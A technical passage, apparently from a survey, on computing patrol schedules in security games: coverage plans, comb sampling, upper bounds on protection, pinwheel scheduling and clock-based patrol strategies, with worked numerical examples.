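Earlier methods listed every way of placing the patrollers. Ten patrollers can be placed on 100 targets in 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, but a coverage plan needs only 100 numbers, one for each target. Kiekintveld and colleagues used coverage plans in ORIGAMI and in ERASER, which is slower but does not need ORIGAMI's assumption about payoffs. ERASER is a mixed-integer programme, meaning that some of its variables must be whole numbers. It chooses the coverages and the attacked target to maximise the defender's payoff, on the condition that no other target would give the intruder a higher payoff.

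They compared both with DOBSS, the method behind the Los Angeles airport checkpoints and the fastest one then known for general leader–follower games.

| Game | Targets | Patrollers | DOBSS | ERASER | ORIGAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport dog patrols | 8 | 6 | 0.94 s | 0.23 s | |
| Random games | 20 | 5 | 4.68 min | 0.002 s | |
| Random games | 3,000 | 25 | out of memory | 13.30 min | seconds |
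| One very large game | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | | | 1.51 hours |

These times come from a 2009 machine with 2 GB of memory. The paper also mentions a faster variant of ORIGAMI, which finds the final attack set by binary search instead of adding targets one by one. Computing time is therefore not a major obstacle for single-moment attacks with one target per patroller, and estimating the payoffs is much harder.

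### From probabilities to actual patrollers

A guard cannot directly follow a coverage of 0.722. In each step, the defender has to send whole patrollers to particular targets so that each target is guarded as often as the plan requires. Drawing separately for each target does not work because, with coverages of 0.833, 0.722 and 0.444, all three targets would be drawn 27% of the time, and there are only two patrollers.

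In *Urban Security* (2010), Tsai, Yin and colleagues solve this with comb sampling, which they devised for police checkpoints on city roads. The defender lays the coverages end to end on a line of total length k. The defender then draws one random number y between 0 and 1 and guards the targets whose segments contain y, y + 1, y + 2 and so on up to y + k − 1. For the two-patroller plan, target 1 occupies the line from 0 to 0.833, target 2 from 0.833 to 1.556 and target 3 from 1.556 to 2.

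| Random number y | Segment at y | Segment at y + 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.556 | target 1 | target 2 | 0.556 |
| 0.556 to 0.833 | target 1 | target 3 | 0.278 |
| 0.833 to 1 | target 2 | target 3 | 0.167 |

Target 1 appears in the first two rows, so its coverage is 0.556 + 0.278 = 0.833, and the other two targets also get exactly their intended coverage. The method always works because the points are exactly 1 apart and no segment is longer than 1. Two points therefore never land in the same segment, and the chance that a segment contains a point equals the segment's length.

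Patrollers may also differ in what they can guard, as when only some have dogs. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) handles this with a table of how often each patroller should be at each target. If no row or column sums to more than 1, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some random mixture of whole assignments matches the table exactly, and a standard algorithm finds one quickly.

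Several mixtures can give the same coverages. They are equally good if the intruder sees nothing of the current assignment, but not if the intruder learns part of it. In an example from Xu, Jiang and colleagues, two patrollers guard four targets. If target 1 or 2 is attacked, the defender's payoff is 1 if it is guarded and −2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The best coverages are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which give the defender an expected payoff of 0. Now suppose the intruder can see whether target 1 is guarded before choosing where to attack.

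| How the defender draws assignments | Expected payoff after the leak |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | −1.33 |
| Comb sampling, with the targets secretly shuffled before each draw | −1 |
| A mixture of all six pairs from Xu, Jiang and colleagues | −0.89 |
| Best plan against this leak | −0.33 |

The first row shows comb sampling with the targets placed on the line in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. An intruder who sees a guard at target 1 then knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. Shuffling the order has no drawback and keeps each target's coverage exact, so it seems worth doing in any case. The best plan always guards target 1, so watching that target reveals nothing. Such a plan is much harder to find in general, because the defender must track which targets are guarded together.

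*The Curse of Correlation in Security Games and Principle of Max-Entropy* (Xu, Tambe and colleagues, 2017) gives a worse case, in which two rangers protect four areas using a random draw from only three patrol plans. A poacher who checks one area in the morning can always find an unguarded area that afternoon. The proposed remedy is to choose the mixture of plans with the highest entropy (roughly, the least predictable) among all those that give the right coverages. Finding this mixture is computationally hard in general but manageable with a few patrollers.

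### When one patroller covers a bundle of targets

An air marshal who flies out and back protects two flights with one assignment. ERASER-C, an extension of ERASER, handles such bundles of flights by choosing a probability for each bundle and, for each target, adding up the probabilities of the bundles that include it to get its coverage. However, there may be no way to draw assignments that produces those probabilities.

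Jain, Kardeş and colleagues describe an example in *Optimal defender allocation for massive security games*. Three marshals protect five flights arranged in a ring. Each marshal can take any two neighbouring flights, and no flight may carry more than one marshal. ERASER-C in effect gives each of the five pairs a probability of 1/2. This seems to use only 2.5 marshals and to give every flight a coverage of 1, since each flight belongs to two pairs. But only two pairs fit on the ring without overlapping, so at least one flight is always unguarded, and the highest coverage that all five can have is 0.8. The defender gets 1 if the attacked flight is guarded and −5 if not, so ERASER-C calculates a payoff of 1, although the best possible is −0.2.

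Letting marshals share a flight would fix this example, since three marshals could then cover all five flights, but the problem remains in others. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr describe six targets linked in two separate triangles, and three patrollers who each cover two linked targets. The patrollers can cover at most five of the six targets, because covering a whole triangle takes two of them. Yet giving each of the six links a probability of 1/2 again appears to cover every target.

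They also worked out when a planner can find the best strategy in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The other cases are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly.

| Targets per patroller | Identical patrollers | Different kinds of patrollers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2, always one outbound and one return flight | polynomial | NP-hard |
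| 2, any pairs | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hard cases remain hard even if the game is zero-sum and patrollers can skip targets. The proof for bundles of three uses a game in which each patroller is assigned one triple of targets from an allowed list, and there are a third as many patrollers as targets. The defender can guarantee full protection only if some of the triples cover every target exactly once. Deciding whether such a selection exists is a well-known NP-hard problem, and any method that always found the best patrol plan would solve it.

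Some bundles with more structure are easier. *Additive Security Games* (2022) reports that polynomial-time methods exist for identical patrollers who each cover a stretch of a line, as guards along a fence might. But uncertainty about the intruder can make even single-target assignments hard. Conitzer reports in *Open problem* (2026) that finding the best strategy to commit to is NP-hard if the intruder may be one of several types with different payoffs.

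NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and planners can often solve the games they actually face. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues built a method called ASPEN that works with complete assignments of all the patrollers, so the defender can carry out every plan it produces. It starts with a few assignments and finds the best mixture of them. It then searches for the new assignment that would improve the result most, adds it, and repeats until no addition helps. In tests with 200 targets, 10 patrollers and 1,000 possible bundles of five targets each, there were up to 2.6 × 10²³ possible assignments, and ASPEN needed to generate an average of only 941 of them.

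## Calculating the best protection a given number of patrollers can achieve

When an attack takes several steps, a target's protection depends on how many visits it gets during the attack, so the defender has to plan when visits happen as well as how often. Finding the best schedule can be very hard, but the defender can calculate an upper bound on protection, and so a lower bound on expected damage, without designing a schedule.

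A planner can use this bound to decide whether to keep improving a schedule. If a schedule has an expected damage of $1,100 and the bound is $1,090, there is little point in improving it, but if the bound is $400, it may be worth trying. The planner can also calculate the smallest number of patrollers that could meet a goal, and so rule out a budget that is too small early on. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Synthesis of Efficient Regular Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, note that earlier methods for patrolling games produced strategies without showing how far they were from optimal.

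### Targets of equal value

Start with one patroller, perfect detection (p = 1) and targets that are all worth 1. The level of protection is then the probability v of stopping an attack. Brázdil and colleagues bounded it in 2015 by counting visits:

1. The intruder can attack any target at any time. In every d consecutive steps, the guard must therefore visit a target with attack length d with probability at least v.
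2. The average number of visits in those d steps is also at least v, because the probability of one or more visits is never higher than the average number of visits.
3. Over a long period, the target therefore needs at least v/d visits per step.
4. The guard makes one visit per step, so the sum of v/d over all targets is at most 1.

This gives

v ≤ 1 / (sum of 1/d over all targets)

We can make step 3 exact by choosing a period whose length is a multiple of every attack length and dividing it into blocks of d steps for each target.

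If n targets all have attack length d, the bound is d/n. For two targets with attack length 2 and three with attack length 3, the sum is 2/2 + 3/3 = 2, so the bound is 1/2. The strategy with two loops and a coin toss, described earlier for these five targets, achieves 1/2, so it is optimal.

With k patrollers there are k visits per step, so the bound is k times as high, up to a maximum of 1. *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* (2017) similarly proves that k patrollers moving along a network intercept an attack with probability at most k times that of one patroller. They reach that limit only if each patrols optimally and no two ever intercept the same attack. In one example with seven places in a line, four times the single-patroller probability is 20/21, but four patrollers can achieve only 6/7.

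The counting argument does not use the map of permitted moves, so the bound holds for every map. It also holds whether or not the intruder can see the guard, because the intruder in step 1 could choose the target and time in advance. But because the bound ignores travel and observation, it can be too optimistic when either one affects how much protection the guard can achieve.

### When one patroller can stop every attack

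If the sum of 1/d is at most 1, the bound allows one patroller to provide complete protection. The patroller must visit each target at least once in every d steps, a task computer scientists call pinwheel scheduling. This is not always possible, even when the sum is at most 1.

For three targets with attack lengths 2, 3 and 6, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. To protect the first target completely, the guard must visit it just before and just after each visit to the third. The second target then goes three steps without a visit, which is long enough for an attack to succeed. Randomising cannot prevent this, because complete protection requires every possible route to be safe. Since an optimal strategy always exists, the best achievable protection for these targets is strictly below 1.

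The same problem arises no matter how long the third attack takes, so a sum only slightly above 5/6 can be too high. *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (Kawamura, 2026) proved that a valid schedule always exists when the sum is 5/6 or less, as Chan and Chin had conjectured in 1993. The proof merges targets with long attack lengths, since two targets with attack length 20 can take turns using the visits for one target with attack length 10. Merging and some rounding reduce the problem to about 25.6 million cases, which a computer search settled.

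For one patroller with perfect detection who can reach any target in one step, the results are:

| Sum of 1/d | Can one patroller stop every attack? |
|---|---|
| 5/6 or less | yes |
| above 5/6, up to 1, with at most two different attack lengths | yes |
| above 5/6, up to 1, with three or more different attack lengths | sometimes |
| above 1 | no |

In the third row, the planner has to search for a repeating schedule. One exists for attack lengths 3, 4, 5 and 8, where the sum is 0.908. The search can be slow because the number of situations to check grows exponentially with the number of targets.

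### Unequal values and imperfect detection

The general bound is also based on counting visits, but calculating it first requires finding the lowest damage achievable with a given average number of visits. Q is the average number of visits to a target during one attack length. After c visits, the intruder's chance of success is (1 − p)^c. Each extra visit reduces this chance by less than the previous one did, so the defender should keep c as steady as possible.

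Suppose p = 0.7 and Q = 1.5. If half of all attacks meet one visit and half meet two, an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.195. If half meet no visits and half meet three, an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.514.

Lin (2019), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, gives a short proof that an even spread is always best. The probability of detecting an attack equals

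p × P(c ≥ 1) + p(1 − p) × P(c ≥ 2) + p(1 − p)² × P(c ≥ 3) + …

The probabilities P(c ≥ 1), P(c ≥ 2) and so on add up to Q, and none can exceed 1. Earlier terms have larger weights, so the defender should raise P(c ≥ 1) to 1 first, then P(c ≥ 2), and continue until Q runs out. The number of visits then only takes the two whole values on either side of Q, or always equals Q if Q is whole. Writing ⌊Q⌋ for Q rounded down, the lowest possible expected damage at a target of value α is

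α × (1 − p)^⌊Q⌋ × (1 − p(Q − ⌊Q⌋))

Brázdil and colleagues use the same formula in their 2018 bound, but their proof treats visits in different steps as independent, which is not true of every strategy. For example, suppose a guard walks the cycle 1, 2, 3 from a secret starting door, visiting each door with probability 1/3 in each step. The guard detects a two-step attack with probability 2/3, but treating the steps as independent gives 5/9. The formula is still correct because Lin's proof does not need independence.

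The rest of the derivation follows the equal-value case. Suppose a strategy keeps the expected damage at or below D wherever and whenever the intruder attacks. Every target worth more than D then needs an average of at least Q visits in every d steps, where Q solves

α × (1 − p)^⌊Q⌋ × (1 − p(Q − ⌊Q⌋)) = D

Such a target uses at least Q/d visits per step, and k patrollers make k visits per step. The lowest damage that the bound allows is therefore the D for which

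k = sum of Q/d over the targets with Q > 0

The corresponding bound on the level of protection is α_max − D.

### Solving the equations

For a given D, each Q is easy to find. With perfect detection, Q = 1 − D/α. Otherwise, let m be the largest whole number for which α(1 − p)^m is at least D. Then

Q = m + (1 − D / (α(1 − p)^m)) / p

For a target worth 100 with p = 0.7 and D = 20, one visit leaves a damage of 30 and two leave 9, so m = 1 and Q = 1 + (1 − 20/30)/0.7 = 1.476. Raising D lowers the number of visits needed, so a computer can find the right D by bisection. Targets with the same value and attack length share an equation, and the calculation also works if p differs between targets.

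Solving all the equations together can give a negative Q for a target worth less than D. As in the equal-gain rule for single-moment attacks, the planner leaves such targets unvisited and omits them from the sum.

At most one patroller visits a target in each step, so Q also cannot exceed d, and the damage at the target cannot fall below α(1 − p)^d. If p = 1, a second visit during the same attack adds nothing, so the planner should also limit Q to 1. Without these limits, the equations can give damage values lower than any defender could achieve, including negative ones.

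### Six targets

Take six targets worth 6, 6, 3, 3, 2 and 2, all with attack length 2, and let p = 1. For one patroller, try covering only the four most valuable. Their Q values are 1 − D/6 (twice) and 1 − D/3 (twice), so the budget is

1 = (4 − D)/2

This gives D = 2. The cheapest pair is worth exactly 2, so those targets need no visits. With more patrollers all six need visits, the budget becomes k = 3 − D, and the results are:

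| Patrollers | Q for the 6s | Q for the 3s | Q for the 2s | Lowest expected damage | Highest level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The defender can achieve all three results. Brázdil and colleagues give a schedule that achieves the level of 5 with two patrollers. A fourth patroller would not improve the protection. Without the limit on Q, the equation for four patrollers would give a damage of −1.

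Now suppose the defender wants to know how many patrollers it takes to reduce the expected damage to 0.5. The required Q values are 11/12 for the 6s, 5/6 for the 3s and 3/4 for the 2s. With two targets of each value and an attack length of 2, the number of patrollers is

11/12 + 5/6 + 3/4 = 2.5

The defender therefore needs at least three patrollers. Three can stop every attack, so in this example a goal of 0.5 requires as many patrollers as complete protection.

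If each visit detects an attack only 70% of the time, the picture changes:

| Patrollers | Lowest damage, p = 1 | Lowest damage, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.54 |

With two patrollers, each of the most valuable targets gets an average of 1.11 visits per attack. More than one visit is useful because the second can catch an intruder whom the first missed. No number of patrollers can reduce the damage to 0.5. Even a patroller who never leaves a target worth 6 makes only two visits during an attack, so the damage is still 6 × 0.3² = 0.54. To reduce the damage further, the defender would need more reliable detection or a way to slow intruders down.

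### Why the bound can be out of reach

For the three doors, the sum of 1/d is 3/2, so the bound is 2/3. The best strategy against an intruder who sees the guard achieves only 0.618. A short argument shows why no strategy can reach 2/3 against this intruder.

The guard makes two visits in any two steps. If each of the three doors is to have a 2/3 chance of a visit in those steps, whatever the guard has done so far, the guard must visit two different doors on average. The guard can therefore never visit the same door twice in a row. The guard must also return to each door with probability 2/3 exactly two steps after visiting it, regardless of where the guard goes in between.

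Suppose the guard has just visited door 1 and then door 2. The next visit must be to door 1 with probability 2/3, and so to door 3 with probability 1/3. If the guard goes to door 1, the visit after that must be to door 2 with probability 2/3, and so to door 3 with probability 1/3. An intruder who starts at door 3 just after the guard's visit to door 2 is therefore caught with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, which is less than 2/3.

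An intruder who could not see the guard would not know when to exploit this, so the cycle with a secret starting door can reach the bound.

Being watched does not always hurt the defender, however. Lin studies patrollers who pass a single location at a limited average rate, and proves that the best detection probability is the same whether or not the intruder can see them. Suppose an average of 3.2 patrollers pass during an attack. If they come at equal intervals, an intruder who starts just after one has passed meets only three. The defender can instead space three patrollers evenly in each attack length and add a fourth with probability 0.2. An intruder who starts at any time then meets three patrollers with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2, which is the even spread that the bound assumes. The difficulty with the three doors is that the guard's visits must suit all of them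 at once.

The bound can be too optimistic, so the minimum number of patrollers calculated from it can be too low. For a protection of 0.65 at the three doors, the formula gives 0.65 × 3/2 = 0.975, which rounds up to one patroller. But one patroller can achieve a protection of only 0.618, so the defender needs two.

A planner can estimate how far the bound might be from the true optimum by adding imaginary targets. Brázdil and colleagues show that the defender can reach the bound when every target is accessible in one step and the number of targets with the same value and attack length is a multiple of that attack length. Adding targets cannot make the defender's task easier, so rounding each group up to the next multiple gives a level of protection that the defender can achieve. For three doors, this means adding a fourth, which gives 1/2, so the true optimum is between 1/2 and 2/3. For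 1,001 doors, it is between 2/1,002 and 2/1,001, a difference of about 0.1%. The bound is therefore most reliable for large groups of similar targets. In Brázdil and colleagues' tests with millions of cameras, their schedules came within a dollar of it.

In small games, accounting for what the intruder sees can give a tighter bound on protection. Kučera and Lamser (2016), in *Regular Strategies and Strategy Improvement*, consider five equally valuable targets with attack length 3, in a model that also counts the visit under way when the attack starts. Counting visits in the usual way gives an upper bound of 3/5, but the intruder can see which target the guard is at and attack another. The guard then has only two steps to reach the other four, so at least one of them is visited with probability at most 1/2. Kučera and Lamser give a strategy that achieves this bound.

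The gap can be much larger when patrollers cannot reach every target in one step. Suppose there are n targets, each with attack length n. The bound is 1 on any map, but one patroller can stop every attack only if some closed route visits each target exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a route is NP-hard. Brázdil and colleagues show that if there is no such route, the intruder can succeed with probability at least 1/n.

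The 2018 method of Klaška and colleagues takes the map into account. It calculates an upper bound on the protection patrollers can achieve against an intruder who may delay the attack by only a limited number of steps, and the bound approaches the true optimum as the limit rises. Computing time grows exponentially with the limit, but the method often finishes quickly on maps with few connections, such as those of streets or corridors.

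## Building a schedule when every target can be reached in one step

If patrollers can switch between any two targets in one step, as with camera feeds or software, the defender can build a schedule that reaches or comes close to the upper bound on protection. The defender splits the targets into small sets, gives each set a simple rotation, and at each step randomly chooses which sets the patrollers will visit.

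### Strategies that follow a clock

Brázdil and colleagues call a strategy modular if the next move depends only on the current step of a repeating cycle, so the defender has to remember only that step. The length of the cycle is the least common multiple of the attack lengths, so targets with attack lengths 2 and 3 need a six-step cycle.

The clock rule for the three doors is modular, with a two-step cycle. The rule of never checking the same door twice in a row is positional because it depends on where the guard is now. Kučera (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Approach to Security Problems*, points out that modular strategies do not include positional ones. He says modular strategies are not weak, even though they ignore so much. One advantage is that the random draws in different steps are independent, so an intruder who has watched every past visit knows no more about the next one than an intruder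 who knows only the strategy and the time.

The main advantage of modular strategies is that the defender can combine them. Suppose one patroller has to protect two sets of targets, and the defender already has a strategy for each set. In each step, the defender picks a set at random and uses that set's strategy to pick the target. A modular strategy has an instruction for step 17 regardless of where the patroller was in step 16. A history-dependent strategy needs an unbroken record of patrols in its own set, but that record has a gap whenever the patroller is in the other set. With several patrollers, the number in each set also changes from step to step. As a result, a history-dependent strategy may have no instruction for the history that has occurred.

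### The three doors

For the three doors, doors 1 and 2 form one set and door 3 forms another. The guard's strategy for the first set is to look at door 1 in even steps and door 2 in odd steps. In each step, the guard follows this alternation with probability x and otherwise looks at door 3.

As with the clock rule, the guard has one chance to catch an intruder who breaks in at door 1 or 2, and two chances at door 3. The probability of catching the intruder is therefore x at door 1 or 2 and 1 − x² at door 3.

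Raising x helps doors 1 and 2 but hurts door 3, so the guard does best when the two are equal:

x = 1 − x²

The positive solution is the clock rule's 0.618. Brázdil and colleagues say the proof that this is optimal is non-trivial and specific to this game.

The alternation between doors 1 and 2 has to advance at every step, even while the guard is at door 3. If the guard paused it instead and later resumed with whichever door was due, an intruder could start on door 1 just after the guard had checked it. The guard would then have to choose the first set twice in a row to return in time, which happens with probability x². Setting x² equal to 1 − x² gives a protection of only 1/2.

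Brázdil and colleagues showed in 2015 that a combined strategy protects each set with at least that set's own level of protection multiplied by the probability of choosing it. Here both sets have perfect protection on their own, so this cruder calculation guarantees the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is also at most 1/2. The true figure is higher because the guard has two chances at door 3.

### The 2018 algorithm

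The 2018 algorithm applies the same idea to any number of patrollers, unequal values and imperfect detection:

1. Group the targets that have the same value α and the same attack length d.
2. Split each group into full sets of exactly d targets. Any remaining targets form one smaller, leftover set. (The paper rounds the number of full sets up, where it should round down.)
3. Arrange the q targets of each set in a circle. When the set has j patrollers, they visit j neighbouring targets, and the block moves one place round the circle in each step. In a leftover set, the rotation makes as many complete laps as fit into d steps. In any steps that remain, the patrollers go to j targets drawn at random from the set. After d steps, the pattern starts again.
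4. Choose the average number of patrollers, E, for each set so that the expected damage is the same everywhere and the averages add up to k. If E is negative for some set, its targets need no visits, so remove them and solve again.
5. In each step, draw the actual number of patrollers for each set. This is always one of the two whole numbers on either side of E. A set with E = 1.3 gets one patroller 70% of the time and two patrollers 30% of the time.

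The numbers drawn in step 5 have to add up to k. The defender can draw them this way by laying the fractional parts of the averages end to end and applying comb sampling, described earlier for single-moment attacks.

Letting the number of patrollers vary more widely would reduce protection. In a set of two targets with attack length 2 and perfect detection, one patroller who is always there stops every attack. If the set instead gets no patrollers half the time and two the other half, the average is the same, but an attack succeeds whenever the draw gives zero twice in a row, which happens with probability 1/4.

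### The protection formula

For a given set, let K be E rounded down and let λ = E − K, which is the probability that the set gets one extra patroller in a given step. Let L be the number of complete laps that fit into d steps, and r the number of steps left over. The level of protection for a target in the set is

α_max − α × (1 − p)^(K × L) × (1 − pλ)^L × (1 − p(K + λ)/q)^r

Everything after the first minus sign is the expected damage. It is the target's value multiplied by the probability that the intruder escapes three kinds of visit:

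- **(1 − p)^(K × L)** covers the K patrollers who are always in the set. Each visits the target once per lap, so there are K × L certain visits, and all of them have to fail.
- **(1 − pλ)^L** covers the extra patroller. Once per lap, the extra patroller's place on the circle falls on the target. Somebody is in that place with probability λ and detects the attack with probability p.
- **(1 − p(K + λ)/q)^r** covers the random steps at the end of the pattern. On average, K + λ patrollers choose among q targets, so each target gets a visit with probability (K + λ)/q.

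The factors can be multiplied because the draws in different steps are independent. Any d consecutive steps contain each step of the d-step pattern exactly once, so the formula gives the same result whenever the attack starts, and the intruder gains nothing from timing it.

Sets of the same size within a group share an equation. Each group has at most two set sizes, so the number of unknowns depends on the number of kinds of target, not the number of targets. Bisection can solve the equations, as it does for the upper bound. Brázdil and colleagues add that the method needs only slight changes if p differs between targets.

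### Full sets and leftover sets

In a full set, q = d, so the rotation makes exactly one lap per attack and leaves no random steps. The expected damage is then

α × (1 − p)^K × (1 − pλ)

This is the lowest damage that the upper bound allows for an average of E visits per attack. The set also uses no more patrollers than the bound requires, because each of its d targets needs E/d visits per step, for a total of E. If every group splits evenly into full sets, the schedule therefore reaches the bound and is optimal.

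A leftover set wastes some visits. In the three-door example, the guard looks at door 3 with probability 0.382 in each step, or 0.764 times per break-in on average, but catches the intruder there with probability 0.618. The difference of 0.146 is the probability that the guard looks at door 3 in both steps, in which case the second look adds nothing. Doors 1 and 2 form a full set, so the guard never looks at either one twice during one break-in.

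Each group has at most one leftover set, so the waste matters less as the group grows. The table shows this for one guard and equally valuable doors that take two steps to break into, alongside results for a guard who picks a door at random in each step. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* gives the general formula for such independent draws: a guard who picks target i with probability π in each step catches a d-step attack there with probability 1 − (1 − π)^d.

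| Doors | Independent draws | Clock schedule | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5556 | 0.6180 | 0.6667 |
| 5 | 0.3600 | 0.3904 | 0.4000 |
| 7 | 0.2653 | 0.2824 | 0.2857 |
| 101 | 0.01970 | 0.01980 | 0.01980 |

With 101 doors, even independent draws come within about 0.5% of the bound, because the guard rarely checks the same door twice during a break-in. Scheduling visits by the clock helps most when the guard can visit each target about once per attack. For example, with six targets and an attack length of 6, a guard who visits the targets in rotation stops every attack, while one who draws each target independently stops only 66.5%.

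### Six targets and two patrollers

The six targets from the previous section are worth 6, 6, 3, 3, 2 and 2. All have attack length 2, and detection is perfect. Each pair of equal value forms a full set, which one patroller can protect completely by alternating between its two targets. With only two patrollers, one of the three pairs must be left without a patroller in each step.

If the defender leaves out a pair of value α with probability z, an attack there causes an expected damage of αz. The damage is the same everywhere if z is D/6, D/3 and D/2 for the three pairs. These probabilities have to add up to 1, so D = 1. The defender therefore leaves out the 6s with probability 1/6, the 3s with probability 1/3 and the 2s with probability 1/2. Labelling the targets in each pair a and b gives the full schedule:

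| Probability | Visits in an even step | Visits in an odd step |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6a and 3a | 6b and 3b |
| 1/3 | 6a and 2a | 6b and 2b |
| 1/6 | 3a and 2a | 3b and 2b |

The defender makes a fresh draw in each step. Suppose the intruder attacks 3b. Only the odd step matters, and the defender visits 3b in that step with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The expected damage is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the lower bound on damage for two patrollers. If the defender used the same probabilities in every step, chosen to protect all six targets equally well, the expected damage would be 1.40.

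With a detection probability of 0.7, the equations give averages of 1.114 patrollers for the 6s, 0.640 for the 3s and 0.246 for the 2s. One patroller now permanently alternates between the 6s. The other goes to the 3s with probability 0.640, to the 2s with probability 0.246, and to whichever 6 the first patroller is not visiting with probability 0.114. The expected damage is 1.66, which again matches the bound.

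### A method that resembles Euclid's algorithm

The random steps at the end of a leftover set's pattern are simple but slightly wasteful, because the patroller can visit the same target more than once. The 2015 method avoids some of this waste. It handles one patroller with perfect detection and n equally valuable targets that share an attack length d.

The method is a procedure that starts with all n targets and d steps and then applies itself to smaller problems. At each stage it has some number of targets N, some number of steps T, and a weight w, which is the probability that the guard attends to these targets in a given step. There are four cases:

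- **N is a multiple of T.** Split the targets into T equal groups, one for each step, and visit a random target from the current group. Each target gets a visit with probability wT/N, and never more than one.
- **T is a multiple of N.** Loop through the targets T/N times. Each target gets at least one visit with probability 1 − (1 − w)^(T/N).
- **N is larger than T but not a multiple of it.** Separate the largest possible multiple of T targets from the rest. Apply the procedure to both parts, and divide w between them so that all targets have equal protection.
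- **T is larger than N but not a multiple of it.** Loop through the targets for as many complete laps as fit, then apply the procedure to the same targets and the remaining steps. An attack succeeds only if it escapes both the laps and the remaining steps.

The method works much like Euclid's algorithm, applied to the number of targets and the number of steps. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing one by the other, then repeating with the divisor and the remainder.

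Take ten targets with attack length 6. Six of them form a full set, which the guard attends to with probability x, and four are left over. One lap through these four takes four of the six steps. For the two steps that remain, the guard splits the four targets into two pairs and visits a random target from one pair in each step. An attack on a leftover target escapes the lap with probability x and the remaining steps with probability 1 − (1 − x)/2. Equal protection requires

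x = 1 − x × (1 + x)/2

which gives x = 0.5616. The 2018 algorithm would choose among all four targets in both remaining steps, and its protection is 0.5582. The upper bound is 0.6.

Brázdil and colleagues also tried a deliberately awkward case with about 7.1 × 10¹⁷ targets and an attack length of about 3.7 × 10¹⁶. The procedure needed 30 equations, which the mathematical software Maple solved in a fraction of a second. The resulting protection, 0.05247, is less than 0.01% below the upper bound.

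If d divides n, the schedule reaches the bound and is therefore optimal. Brázdil and colleagues credit Lamser with a proof that it is also optimal for d = 2 and any odd number of targets. The clock schedules in the table of doors are therefore optimal, and the remaining gaps exist because no schedule can reach the bound in those cases. Brázdil and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the method is optimal for every n and d. Kučera still listed calculating optimal strategies for all cases as future work in a 2018 presentation, and the conjecture seems to remain open. If it is false, the schedule falls short of the optimum by at most its gap to the bound, which is 0.038 for the ten targets.

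### Why remembering recent visits is not enough

The 2015 paper's five-target example, mentioned earlier, makes it possible to see exactly where a memory of recent visits fails. Targets A0 and A1 have attack length 2, and targets B0, B1 and B2 have attack length 3. All are equally valuable, and there is one guard. In each step, the guard tosses a fair coin to choose between the two loops in this timetable:

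| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A0 | A1 | A0 | A1 | A0 | A1 |
| Tails | B0 | B1 | B2 | B0 | B1 | B2 |

After step 5, the timetable repeats. Any two consecutive steps include A0 and A1 once each, and any three include each B target once. The guard therefore has one chance to stop any attack and takes it with probability 1/2, which is the upper bound. A guard who chose uniformly among all five targets would achieve only 0.36, and one who drew targets independently with the best probabilities would achieve 0.429.

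A guard who wants to reach 1/2 cannot waste any visits, because each target needs an average of half a visit in every attack length, and this takes up all of the guard's time. Two visits to a target during one attack would waste one of them. After visiting B0, the guard therefore has to stay away for two steps and return in the third with probability exactly 1/2. That chance already provides the half visit that B0 needs in the three steps starting then, so the guard's next chance to visit B0 comes three steps later. The same reasoning fixes the steps in which the guard can visit every other target.

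Now suppose the guard remembers only the last K targets visited. Sooner or later the coin will come up heads K times in a row, and the guard will remember only alternating visits to A0 and A1. The guard can then tell which A target is due but not which of the three B targets is, because that depends on when the run of heads began. The guard has to use the same probabilities in all three situations, although each requires different ones. A larger K only makes such runs rarer, and the intruder can wait for one. The six-step counter always shows which A and B targets are due, and it has only six values, while there are nearly ten million possible sequences of ten visits to five targets.

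In this example, the attack lengths determine how much the guard has to remember. When patrollers can make only certain moves, choosing how much memory to use for each location is a well-known open and hard problem, according to Kůr and colleagues.

A clock is not always enough either. In the five-target game that Kučera and Lamser study, the visit under way when the attack starts also counts, and the best possible protection is 1/2. The guard achieves this by always choosing between two targets with equal probability and remembering the one not chosen. Suppose the guard went from c to b instead of e, and then from b to a instead of d. The next choice is between c and e, and the one after that is between b and d, so the guard visits each of the other four targets within two steps with probability 1/2. A list of past visits would not be enough, because if the guard happens to repeat the route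 a, c, b, the target paired with c switches between d and e from one lap to the next.

With five targets and an attack length of 2, no modular strategy can achieve a protection of more than 2/5 in that model. Such a strategy does not depend on where the guard is, so its next two visits are spread over all five targets instead of four. The simple positional rule of moving to a random other target in each step achieves a higher protection of 7/16. In the general model, however, the attacker can strike the target that the guard has just left, which the positional rule protects with probability only 1/4, compared with 0.390 under the clock schedule.

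## Spacing visits when the intruder cannot see the patrollers

If the intruder cannot see the patrollers, the defender can follow a fixed route from a secret, randomly chosen starting point, which is simpler than a clock schedule. At the three doors, this plan raises protection from 0.618 to 2/3, but it gives no protection if the intruder can see the guard.

### What it is worth to stay hidden

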